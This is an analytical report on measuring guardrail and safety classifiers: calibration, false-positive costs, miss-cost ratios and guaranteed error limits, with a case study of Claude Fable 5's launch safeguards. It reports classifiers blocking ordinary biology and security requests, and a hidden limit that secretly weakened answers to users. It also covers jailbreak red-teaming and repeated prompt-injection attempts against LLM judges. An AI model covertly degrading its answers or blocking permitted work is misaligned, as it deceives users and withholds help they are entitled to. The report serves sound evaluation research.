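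Different prompts alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large. ShieldGemma needs a written guideline to judge content against, and evaluators have to turn its output into a verdict, so a difference in either step could be the cause. A company should test ShieldGemma in its own configuration before relying on either result.

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, describes its prompts and settings in more detail. It compares specialist guard models, OpenAI's moderation service and two general-purpose models on 7,232 prompts from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest. The company partnered with NVIDIA, whose own guard models are in the comparison, but says it carried out the analysis independently.

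For models that need a written policy, such as ShieldGemma and gpt-oss-safeguard, Artificial Analysis wrote one broad policy for each type of interface. It ran the others, including NVIDIA's, with their built-in or documented instructions. Both choices are reasonable, but the first group's scores partly measure how well Artificial Analysis's wording suits each model.

Artificial Analysis's main ranking uses F1 averaged over the three datasets. About 7% of the ToxicChat prompts are toxic, while 44% of the XSTest prompts are unsafe. Because of this difference, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate on both would have an F1 of 0.70 on ToxicChat and 0.92 on XSTest. Artificial Analysis also charts the detection rate against the share of safe prompts allowed for each dataset. These charts are more useful for choosing a detector.

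### Calibration

ROC curves and matched comparisons use only the order of a detector's scores. If people will read the scores as probabilities, the values matter too. A detector is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence should be right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap. Evaluators sort verdicts into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were right, and average the differences, weighted by the size of the bin:

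$$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\right|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of verdicts in bin *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose a detector gives 60 verdicts at 95% confidence, of which 85% are right, and 40 at 70% confidence, of which 65% are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

Hu found that all six general-purpose models were overconfident, with an average confidence of 94% and an average accuracy of 74%. Among the five ranked models, expected calibration error ranged from 0.127 for OLMo to 0.368 for Llama-3.1-8B. The guard models had lower errors on average, ranging from 0.076 for Aegis to 0.178 for ShieldGemma.

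A detector with a low ECE isn't necessarily good at finding violations. OLMo had the lowest ECE of the five ranked models but missed the most violations. A detector that gives every item in a balanced test a 50% chance of being a violation is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish violations from acceptable requests. A single ECE can also hide differences between harmful and benign items. Llama's ECE was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones, because it rated nearly everything as very likely to be harmful.

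### Temperature scaling

The usual correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by the same number *T*, the temperature:

$$\ln\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{s}{1-s},$$

where *s* is the original score and *s′* the corrected one. A temperature above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5. With *T* = 5:

| Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|
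| 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.71 |
| 0.999 | 0.80 |

Dividing by a positive number never changes which of two log-odds is larger, so the items stay in the same order, and the ROC curve, the AUC and the detection rate at any matched false-positive rate don't change. Verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 don't change either, because 0.5 has log-odds of zero. For any other threshold, the threshold's log-odds must also be divided by *T* to keep the same verdicts. If a company divided the log-odds by *T* = 5 but kept its threshold at 0.9, the detector would flag only items that had originally scored above 0.99998.

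For each model, Hu used half of the items to find the temperature that made the correct labels most probable, then measured ECE on the other half. Over 20 random splits, the average best temperature ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama, and ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Llama's ECE fell from 0.368 to 0.118, but the model still flagged 85% of benign items. Raising its threshold would reduce that figure but cause more misses.

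Those reductions depended on choosing the temperature with data similar to the test data. Earlier, in October 2024, Liu, Huang and colleagues measured nine guard models on 12 datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* and found most of them overconfident. The average ECE on prompts ranged from 0.144 for WildGuard to 0.285 for the original Llama Guard. They then tried a harder case, fitting each model's temperature on XSTest alone and applying it to the other datasets.

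The benefit was small. Llama Guard's average ECE on prompts fell from 0.285 to 0.263, and most of that improvement was on XSTest itself. On the other six prompt datasets, it fell only from about 0.298 to 0.291. For MD-Judge, which classifies chatbots' answers, average ECE rose from 0.114 to 0.145. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a developer should fit the temperature on labelled items from the detector's own traffic and refit it when the traffic changes.

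Temperature-scaled scores still need correcting for the base rate. Hu fitted the temperatures on data that were about half harmful, so if only 1% of requests are violations, a scaled score of 0.80 means about a 4% chance that the request is a violation.

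## What does it cost to block an acceptable request?

A false-positive rate counts every wrongly blocked request equally, but the consequences vary widely. A teacher preparing a biology lesson may lose a minute, while a security team that can't get help during an attack may lose control of its servers. A company can't decide how many false positives to tolerate without some idea of how much harm each one does and whom it affects.

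### Who pays, and what has anyone measured?

| Cost | Who bears it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No help, or worse help | The user | Benchmark scores with and without blocking |
| Delay and abandoned work | The user and their employer | Individual accounts |
| Time spent reviewing flags | The company that runs the detector | Simple to calculate from flag counts |
| Less trust in later flags | Everyone who relies on the detector | Studies of industrial alarms |
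| Protective work left undone | The people whom the user would have protected | Refusal rates, without the resulting harm |
| Lost customers | The company | Anecdotes |

The detector in the earlier million-request example flagged 10,940 requests, 9,990 of which were acceptable. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each flag, the review takes 365 hours, including 333 hours on acceptable requests.

The evidence for the other costs is weaker. Axelsson's evidence on distrust of alarms came from industry, not from people who review chatbot flags, and the refusal rates in the cyber-defence study don't show whether any team lost a system because of a refusal.

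Abandoned work is especially hard to count, because people who give up stop producing flags. If half of a product's biologists leave, its biology flags will roughly halve even if the detector hasn't changed. A genomics researcher whose complaint appears alongside Lambert's *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* won't even try to talk to Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model with strict biology safeguards. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions.

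### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 is the best-documented case of a company deliberately accepting many false positives. Anthropic launched it on June 9, 2026, as its most capable public model, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's output to train a competitor). When a classifier flagged a request in one of Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic later wrote that it had intentionally launched the model with safeguards that blocked almost all biology queries.

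Complaints began within a day. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Claude switched to Opus 4.8 when a reporter asked how misinformation about cancer spreads online and what the different types of cancer are. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, who complained that the classifier treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Other users filed bug reports, including one about editing a security architect's résumé. These accounts show what kinds of requests the classifiers got wrong, but they don't measure how often it happened.

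### What the published percentages count

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure combines all the fallback classifiers, counts a session once no matter how many of its requests fell back, and includes both correct and false flags. It could also be this low even if nearly every biology session had a fallback. If 3% of sessions involved biology and all of them had a fallback, along with 1% of the rest, the overall rate would be about 4%.

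Several other percentages from the same case have different denominators.

| Figure | What it measures | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Share of sessions with a fallback, June | All fallback classifiers together |
| About 0.03% | Share of traffic affected, June | Hidden limits on frontier AI development |
| Under 0.1% | Share of organisations in which that traffic was concentrated, June | Hidden limits on frontier AI development |
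| About 85% | Fall in biology-related fallbacks, August | Biology |
| 60% | Fall in false positives, September | Cybersecurity |

The 0.03% excludes blocks by the biology and cybersecurity classifiers, which caused most of the complaints about ordinary requests being blocked, so it is not Fable's overall block rate. The figure comes from the first version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests. Anthropic rewrote the passage on June 11 and removed the percentages.

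### The safeguard that users couldn't see

The blogger thezvi quotes the original passage in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fable 5 would still answer requests that appeared to concern the development of frontier language models, but less effectively, and the user wouldn't know. Anthropic listed several possible methods for doing this, including rewriting the prompt and adjusting the model's internal activations.

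Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". Anthropic soon made the safeguard visible, and a spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right." Flagged requests of this kind now fall back to an Opus model, like other flagged requests.

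A false positive can do far more harm when it is hidden from the user. An engineer who gets a refusal can ask a colleague or try another model, but one who gets deliberately weakened code may spend days looking for the fault. Users also can't report a mistake they don't know about, so the company gets fewer corrections.

Anthropic explained that a hidden safeguard could be narrow and have very few false positives, but a visible one has to be more robust because people can probe it to find its limits (quoted in Willison, 2026). It warned that users might see more false positives after the change to a visible safeguard. Most users are probably still better off, since they can work around a fallback they know about.

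The small overall percentage also doesn't measure how much the affected organisations lost. If all the affected traffic came from organisations that together sent 0.1% of total traffic, about 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers. Organisations that train AI models probably send more traffic than average, which would lower that rate, but it could still have been many times 0.03%.

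### Does an 85% cut in fallbacks show a better detector?

On August 7, Anthropic announced an update that had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing, across its products combined. It had rewritten the classifier's rules to allow more benign uses, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. It said users would see far fewer fallbacks when they asked about lab results, symptoms or coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still fall back, to what was by then a newer model, Opus 5.

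A fall in flags can come from a better detector, but it can also come from a detector that simply flags less. Suppose 100,000 biology requests include 100 violations, and the original classifier flags 90,000 requests, including all the violations. An 85% cut leaves 13,500 flags, which could come about in any of these ways:

| Change | Violations flagged | Acceptable requests flagged | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
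|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 89,900 | 0% | 90.0% |
| Retraining that separates the classes better | 99 | 13,401 | 1% | 13.4% |
| A higher threshold on the old scores | 80 | 13,420 | 20% | 13.4% |
| Skipping 85% of requests at random | 15 | 13,485 | 85% | 13.5% |

The last three rows are almost identical for acceptable users, who would be equally pleased with each. Only the miss rate separates them.

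Anthropic's only evidence on misses is its statement that it verified the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content (content with both beneficial and harmful uses). It doesn't quantify "generally". A diagram in the announcement shows the classifier's boundary moving to allow more benign requests while harmful and dual-use content stays blocked. The diagram illustrates what Anthropic intended, but raising the threshold would also move the boundary in that direction.

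A real improvement is plausible, because the classifier was retrained and the original was so broad that it left much to improve. Detection rates for both versions on the same held-out violations would show whether the classifier improved. Anthropic may have a good reason to keep those rates private, because attackers could use them to judge whether to keep trying.

Anthropic published more about misses in cybersecurity. At launch, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message requests an external partner sent it, even when the partner used 30 publicly known techniques for getting past safeguards. Anthropic's launch post doesn't give the number of requests, so readers can't work out an upper bound on the miss rate. The result also concerns a different classifier from the one updated in August.

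The 60% cut in cybersecurity false positives came with Fable 5.1 on September 1. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic attributes the cut partly to a policy change that lets people use the model to discover software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. Some of the reduction therefore comes from the looser policy and doesn't show that the detector makes fewer mistakes. Axios describes the figure differently, as roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users, which would include correct flags.

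### How fallbacks changed benchmark scores

The safeguards also affected independent evaluations, and those results come closest to measuring how much help was lost. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Most of these tasks were science questions. Artificial Analysis counted Opus 4.8's answers towards Fable's score, so the published score of 64.9 reflects both models' answers.

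Vals AI, another evaluation company, calculated two scores for Fable, one that included the fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable's score on the company's overall index only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and the rank from second to 94th.

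The 37.6-point gap is the share of questions that Fable refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, assuming Vals scored the same answers both ways. A student who got refusals instead would have missed all those answers. With the fallback, the combined score was 6.8 points short of perfect, so the safeguards can't have lowered it by more than that. For exam questions, a capable fallback recovered most of the correct answers that refusals would have withheld.

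The result was less favourable on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests agents on extended work, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the safeguards diverted particular kinds of task, which may have been harder or easier than the rest. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The evaluators reported refusals on about 35% of tasks, which would give a combined pass rate of 21.0%, but the reported rate is 22.0%.

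Sometimes there was no usable score. Digital Applied (2026) notes that Anthropic left Fable 5 out of its own results for ProgramBench because reconstructing a compiled program sets off the cybersecurity classifiers. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks and false positives, and ARC Prize didn't want to hand over its private questions.

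Blocking acceptable requests also affects buyers, because a blended score may not reflect the performance they will get. A company that writes accounting software may rarely see a fallback, while a biotechnology company may see one on almost every request.

### Was the broad launch justified?

Anthropic argues that misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic, and that perfecting the classifiers first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Biologists lost little compared with that delay, because Opus 4.8, which they had before the launch, still answered their questions afterward. People in other fields gained a better model. Anthropic also benefited, since it had a commercial interest in launching early. According to Goldman, it had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the launch.

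Lambert argues that Anthropic should have set up a programme from the start to give academics and nonprofit researchers access without the safeguards. The blogger cremieux argues in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* that if every future model launched with Fable 5's original biology restrictions, people couldn't ask about their own health or undergraduate coursework, and the search for new therapies would slow down. The harm would grow over time, because each new model would widen the gap between what exists and what biologists can use.

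It is hard to measure either the harm a classifier prevents or the benefit lost when it blocks an acceptable request. In one of Anthropic's tests, small teams with access to the model designed ways to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams of general biologists beat all three teams of specialists. This suggests that the model could help an attacker make up for missing expertise, and equally that a plant scientist loses valuable help when the classifier blocks them. With only three teams of each kind, the evidence for both conclusions is weak.

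Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from novel chemical and biological weapons to be low but very uncertain, and higher than for any earlier model. Outsiders can do little to check this judgment. *Review of the CB risk determination*, which critiques the corresponding assessment for the later Mythos 5.1, points out that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of those risks.

The broad launch is easier to defend for virology than for questions about types of cancer. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of almost certainly benign requests that the original classifier blocked anyway. It took 59 days to stop blocking most of them, although the model was offline for 19 of those days for an unrelated reason. Only Anthropic knows whether a narrower classifier could have been ready sooner. Its decision to fall back instead of refusing at least limited the damage in the meantime.

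### Fallbacks, notices and appeals

A company can reduce the total harm from false positives by making each one less disruptive, even if their number stays the same. The GPQA result shows how well a fallback can work when the weaker model is good enough for the task. A fallback works less well when one flag affects the rest of the conversation. Anthropic explains in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* that a flagged conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. The original message may then trigger the classifier again.

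Users may not know which words caused the problem, because the classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads. Opus has its own safeguards and may block the request too. Developers who use Anthropic's API get a refusal unless they set up the fallback themselves, so a false positive can be much worse for them than for someone using the app.

Users may also have to pay for a blocked request. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic bills for requests that its biology classifier blocks before any answer appears. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens (the units of text that companies charge for), a blocked request with 50,000 tokens of attached documents would cost about $0.50 at the full rate, plus the price of the fallback answer. Anthropic justifies the charge by saying that false-positive rates are lowest in the categories it bills for,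 but it doesn't give the rates.

A visible notice has almost no downside, and it lets users edit the message or take the question elsewhere. Business Insider saw one stating that the safeguards "may flag safe, normal content as well". Users also know that a weaker model wrote the answer, which matters if they are about to rely on it. The notice has to be easy to find, though. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switch to the weaker model in a separate log, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had done the work.

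Anthropic's help page offers a feedback button for reporting mistakes, which is weaker than an appeal, where a person reviews the blocked request and can reverse the decision. Reports may improve the classifier for later users, but they don't help someone who needs the blocked request answered before a deadline.

Reviewers could handle real appeals if few people used them. At a false-positive rate of 0.25%, a million acceptable requests produce 2,500 false flags. If a tenth of those users appealed and each case took five minutes, reviewers would need about 21 hours. They would also have to deal with attackers' appeals, and a human decision would often arrive too late for someone in the middle of a conversation. Appeals would supply labelled examples of false positives, though mainly from persistent users.

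### Verified access for professionals

A more accurate classifier can't help professionals whose legitimate work the policy deliberately blocks. When Fable 5 blocks a virologist developing a vaccine, the flag is correct under Anthropic's policy, which restricts virology. The virologist loses the same help as if the flag had been a mistake, but the loss won't appear in any false-positive rate.

Verified access deals with this by using information about the person as well as the request. Anyone can claim authorisation in a prompt, so the claim is weak evidence, but a checked identity and employer are harder to fake. Suppose a programme admits 60% of legitimate applicants and 2% of malicious ones. The odds that an approved user is malicious are then 30 times lower than the odds for an applicant. If one applicant in 100 is malicious, about one approved user in 3,000 will be. However, 40% of legitimate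 applicants remain blocked.

Anthropic now has a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, but biologists had to wait for theirs. In June, Anthropic expected some researchers to join a biology programme within weeks, but on September 1 it still expected to open enrolment "soon". That month, IntuitionLabs, which sells software to the life sciences industry, described the programme as invite-only. By the time of Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, researchers could apply.

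For some people, applying for an exemption from the safeguards is itself a serious burden. Ounapuu (2026), in *Fuck your AI safeguards*, describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in a product he was building. It found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. To apply, he would have had to wait several business days, send an identity document, and give up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. He instead used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (anyone can download and run it), which confirmed and fixed the problem.

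This is only one angry customer's account. The protective work still got done, so the block caused a delay and a lost customer rather than an insecure product. It probably also prevented little harm, because an attacker could have used the same open model. That argument is weaker for tasks that only the most capable models can do, which are the ones Anthropic says it wants to restrict.

Verification also fails when it can't keep up with demand or can't check the attribute that determines access. On June 12, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1. For those 19 days, Fable 5 answered no acceptable requests, even from people the order didn't cover.

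A company that relies on verified access should publish the median waiting time and the share of legitimate applicants it turns away. Otherwise, it can report a low false-positive rate while many of the people it blocks are still waiting for approval.

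## How should the trade-off be chosen when a miss could be catastrophic?

Verified access and good fallbacks make each false positive less harmful, but a company still has to decide how readily its detector should flag requests. That depends on how much worse a miss is than a false positive. The miss-cost ratio λ (lambda) measures this as the harm from one missed violation divided by the harm from one false positive. If λ is 100, missing one violation is as bad as wrongly blocking 100 acceptable requests.

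### When to flag a single request

Let *p* be the probability that a request is a violation, and count the cost of one false positive as 1. Flagging the request costs 1 if it turns out to be acceptable, so the expected cost is 1 − *p*. Letting it through costs λ if it turns out to be a violation, so the expected cost is *p*λ. Flagging is cheaper when

$$1-p < p\lambda, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

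| λ | Flag if the probability of a violation exceeds | Same threshold as a score on balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.999 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 0.909 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.09 |

The rule uses the probability that a request is a violation in real traffic, so raw scores usually have to be corrected for the base rate first. The last column reverses that correction, converting each probability back to the raw score of a detector calibrated on balanced data, assuming that one request in a thousand is a violation. A developer who leaves such a detector at the default threshold of 0.5 is treating a miss as about 1,000 times as bad as a false positive, probably without having thought about it.

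At λ = 10,000, the rule flags a request that has a 99.98% chance of being acceptable. This follows directly from the assumption that a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false positive, although it looks absurd for a single request.

### The expected cost of a detector

The same reasoning gives the average cost per request of a whole detector:

$$R = (1-\pi)\cdot FPR + \pi\cdot\lambda\cdot(\text{miss rate}),$$

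where π is the base rate. Suppose that π is 0.1% and a detector has three possible settings. Setting A detects 80% of violations with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, B detects 95% with a rate of 1%, and C detects 99% with a rate of 5%. The table gives the total cost per million requests, in units of one false positive.

| | λ = 10 | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 | λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (80%, 0.01%) | **2,100** | 20,100 | 200,100 | 2,000,100 |
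| B (95%, 1%) | 10,490 | **14,990** | 59,990 | 509,990 |
| C (99%, 5%) | 50,050 | 50,950 | **59,950** | **149,950** |
| Flag nothing | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Flag everything | 999,000 | 999,000 | 999,000 | 999,000 |

A is the best choice at λ = 10, B at 100 and C at 10,000. At 1,000, B and C are almost tied. Moving from A to B catches 150 more violations but wrongly flags 9,890 more acceptable requests, or 66 for each extra violation caught. Moving from B to C catches only 40 more violations and wrongly flags 39,960 more acceptable requests, or 999 for each extra violation. A company that can't agree on λ can instead discuss whether catching one more violation is worth blocking 66 acceptable requests, or 999.

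Flagging everything and flagging nothing produce equal losses when λ = (1 − π)/π, which is 999 here. A detector helps most near this value, since at λ ≈ 1,000 the loss with B or C is about 6% of the loss from flagging everything or nothing.

Outside a certain range of λ, using a detector is worse than flagging nothing or flagging everything. At λ = 10, B does slightly worse than flagging nothing. Its precision is 8.7%, just below the 9.1% that the threshold rule requires, so its average flag isn't worth acting on. Once λ passes about 95,000, flagging everything does better than C. Some people would put λ for a pandemic weapon well above that, and the formula then supports refusing a whole class of requests, much as Claude Fable 5's first biology safeguards did.

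### Costs and base rates in Safety-Flag

Hu applied the same cost formula to the six general-purpose models in Safety-Flag. The table shows which model had the lowest cost at each combination of base rate and λ.

| λ | π = 1% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OLMo | OLMo | OLMo | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| 5 | OLMo | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
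| 10 | OLMo | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Gemma |

OLMo, which misses more than half of harmful items, has the lowest cost of any model where violations are rare or misses are given little weight. Gemma, which has the lowest miss rate, has the lowest cost only where violations are common and misses are weighted heavily. This pattern follows from the formula, but Hu compares the models only with each other. In all five cells where OLMo ranks first, flagging nothing would have a lower cost. At π = 1% and λ = 10, for example, the cost per item is 0.151 for OLMo and 0.100 for flagging nothing. In the only cell where Gemma ranks first, the cost is 0.511 for Gemma and 0.500 for flagging everything. Qwen2.5-32B has a lower cost than both baselines in all nine cells where it ranks first.

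The comparison leaves out Llama Guard 3. Based on its error rates on the six datasets Hu used to test guard models, it would have an expected loss of about 0.082 at π = 1% and λ = 10. The model misses a third of harmful items, but it has few enough false positives to be worth running at a low base rate.

The grid stops at λ = 10, which is far too low for a catastrophic miss. At π = 1% and λ = 1,000, flagging everything would give a lower expected loss than using any of the six models.

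### Whose λ?

Nobody has measured λ for a catastrophic harm, and experts could easily disagree by a factor of 1,000 about how often a missed request leads to one. Suppose a false positive costs a user one dollar's worth of time and a catastrophe costs ten billion dollars. If one missed request in a million leads to a catastrophe, λ is 10,000 and C is the best of the three settings. If the figure is one in 100 million, λ is 100 and B is best. If it is one in 100,000, λ is 100,000 and blocking everything is cheapest.

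People who put λ anywhere between 70 and 900 should all choose B, so disagreement about λ matters only if the estimates fall on both sides of a switching point. When they do, the highest estimate has the most influence on the average. Expected loss rises in proportion to λ, so someone who thinks λ is equally likely to be 100 or 10,000 should act as if it were 5,050, which favours C. Similarly, someone who gives a 1% chance to a λ of ten million should block everything, however low they think λ is otherwise. Most people would reject a conclusion that depends so heavily on a guess about an extreme case, which is one reason to prefer a fixed limit on errors.

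The formula also treats every violation in a category as equally harmful. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 violations have a λ of 10 and the other 10 have a λ of 10,000. If a detector misses 50 of the mild ones, the total harm from misses is 500. If it misses 45 mild and 5 serious ones, the total is 50,450. The detection rate is 95% in both cases. Separate thresholds for mild and serious violations are better than one for the whole category. Evaluators should also report the detection rate for the most serious kind separately, even if the test contains few examples of it.

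False positives also vary in severity, and some could be as serious as a miss. Moving from B to C blocks about 40,000 more acceptable requests per million. If one in a thousand of those came from someone trying to prevent the same kind of harm, C would block 40 more protective requests to catch 40 more violations.

### Repeated attempts

A person who wants a harmful answer can try again after a refusal. If the detector misses each attempt independently with probability *m*, the chance that it misses at least one of *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *m*)^*k*.

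| Detection rate | One attempt gets through | At least one of 20 gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 98.8% |
| 95% | 5% | 64% |
| 99% | 1% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 2% |

A detector that catches one version of an attack tends to catch the others, so repeated attempts usually aren't independent. If they were, a detection rate of 95% would do little to stop a determined offender. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, gave a simulated attacker up to 100 tries at each prompt injection and counted a miss if any try got through. Their most cautious detector missed 2% of injections on a single try and at most 7% after 100 tries. With independent attempts, it would have missed 87% after 100 tries.

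The robust detector also blocked 42% of benign items. Another detector missed 37% on a single try and 80% by 40 tries. The simulated attacker isn't the worst case, because a person may learn from each refusal and do better than the formula predicts.

The company can learn from repeated attempts as well. If it suspends an account after three flags, with a 95% detection rate and independent attempts, an offender has only a 14% chance of getting something through before the suspension. But the offender can open new accounts, and users whose acceptable requests keep triggering the detector would be suspended too.

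### Limits on one kind of error

A company can avoid stating λ by setting a limit on one error rate and making the other as low as possible. Of the three settings above, it would choose B if it limited false positives to 1%, and C if it limited misses to 2%.

Setting a limit still implies a view about λ, because choosing B over both alternatives makes sense only if λ is between 66 and 999. A fixed limit also stays the same when the base rate changes. If violations became ten times as common, B would be worth choosing over C only up to a λ of about 99, but a company with a 1% limit on false positives would still choose B. However, a limit is easier to explain, audit and write into a contract than a disputed cost ratio.

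Sometimes no setting satisfies both limits. For example, none of the three settings has both a false-positive rate of at most 0.1% and a miss rate of at most 5%. The company then has to relax a limit, improve the detector or stop offering the service for that kind of request.

### Statistical guarantees

A detector that stays within a limit on test data may exceed it in use. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use labelled calibration examples to choose a threshold that accounts for this. The monitor checks a chatbot's output as it appears and raises an alarm the first time the estimated probability that the output is safe drops below the threshold.

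They offer two guarantees. The weaker one keeps the false-positive rate within the limit on average, over all the calibration sets that chance might have produced. If *k* of *n* acceptable examples trigger a false alarm, the threshold qualifies when

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \epsilon,$$

where ε is the limit. The stronger guarantee keeps the rate within the limit with a stated probability, such as 90%, by requiring an upper confidence bound to stay below ε. With 1,000 acceptable examples and a limit of 1%, the average guarantee allows nine false alarms. An exact 90% bound allows only five. For a limit of 0.1%, even a detector with no false alarms needs 999 examples for the average guarantee and about 2,300 for the stronger one.

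Limiting false positives does not determine how many violations the monitor catches. Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor on two sets of harmful outputs, and false positives stayed within the limits on both. It caught nearly all harmful outputs when the scores came from a model trained for this kind of monitoring, but fewer than 80% when they came from Llama Guard. The method can also limit misses, but the researchers tested that version only on mistakes in mathematics, where a low limit on misses led to a high false-positive rate.

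Jawad and colleagues limit misses for detectors that return only a verdict. Because these detectors have no threshold to adjust, the method adjusts the judging language model's prompt. In the simpler version, a language model writes 20 candidate prompts. The researchers test each on separate labelled data, discard any whose upper confidence bound on misses exceeds the limit, and keep the remaining prompt that blocks the fewest benign items. A more elaborate version keeps rewriting prompts in response to the results, but restricts access to the test data so that the guarantee on misses still holds.

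These are the results of the more elaborate version with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, on new items from two collections of prompt injections:

| Limit on misses | BIPIA: missed | BIPIA: benign blocked | Deepset: missed | Deepset: benign blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 22% | 4% | 6% |
| 20% | 14% | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| 30% | 18% | 11% | 9% | 0% |

Misses stayed within the limit every time, and loosening the limit reduced the number of benign items blocked. The simpler version found no qualifying prompt in 4 of 12 set-ups, which is better than returning a prompt with a false guarantee.

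The limits on the miss rate are loose for a catastrophic harm. With a miss rate of 10%, at least one of 20 independent attempts would get through 88% of the time, and on BIPIA even that limit came with a false-positive rate of 22%. Tighter limits also need many more labelled violations. To certify one of 20 prompts at 90% confidence, the simpler version needs at least 51 violations with no misses for a limit of 10%, about 530 for 1% and about 5,300 for 0.1%, and few companies have that many independent examples of attempts to build a weapon.

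Both guarantees assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Jawad and colleagues say that their guarantee may not hold if the mix of attacks, the users or the judging model changes, and that it doesn't cover an attacker who adapts. The assumption is reasonable for ordinary users, whose requests change slowly, so a guarantee on false positives is fairly credible. It is least reasonable for people trying to cause a catastrophe, so a guarantee on misses is weakest where a company would most want one.

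### Should recall come first?

In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) argue that recall (the detection rate) is the most important measure for safety, because missing harmful content is riskier than flagging safe content. They tested 14 guard models on 79,331 prompts, 54.7% of them unsafe, and ranked the models by recall. The false-positive rates below are calculated from their published precision and recall.

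| Guard model | Detection rate | Precision | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard 4B | 84.0% | 68.8% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 77.3% | 74.9% | 31% |
| WildGuard 7B | 73.8% | 72.9% | 33% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 45.5% | 82.2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 12B | 33.3% | 78.5% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 24.9% | 80.7% | 7% |

A detector that misses three-quarters of violations is a poor safeguard, even if it rarely blocks acceptable requests, and high precision can make it look reliable. If it is the only safeguard against a serious harm, it should fail the evaluation.

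But a detector that flags everything would rank first by recall alone. Qwen Guard, which ranked first here, wrongly flagged 46% of the safe prompts. Its lead also depends on how its "controversial" label is counted. The model can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe. Counting it as safe would have lowered recall from 84.0% to 46.8%, moving the model from first place to tenth, and lowered the false-positive rate to about 7%.

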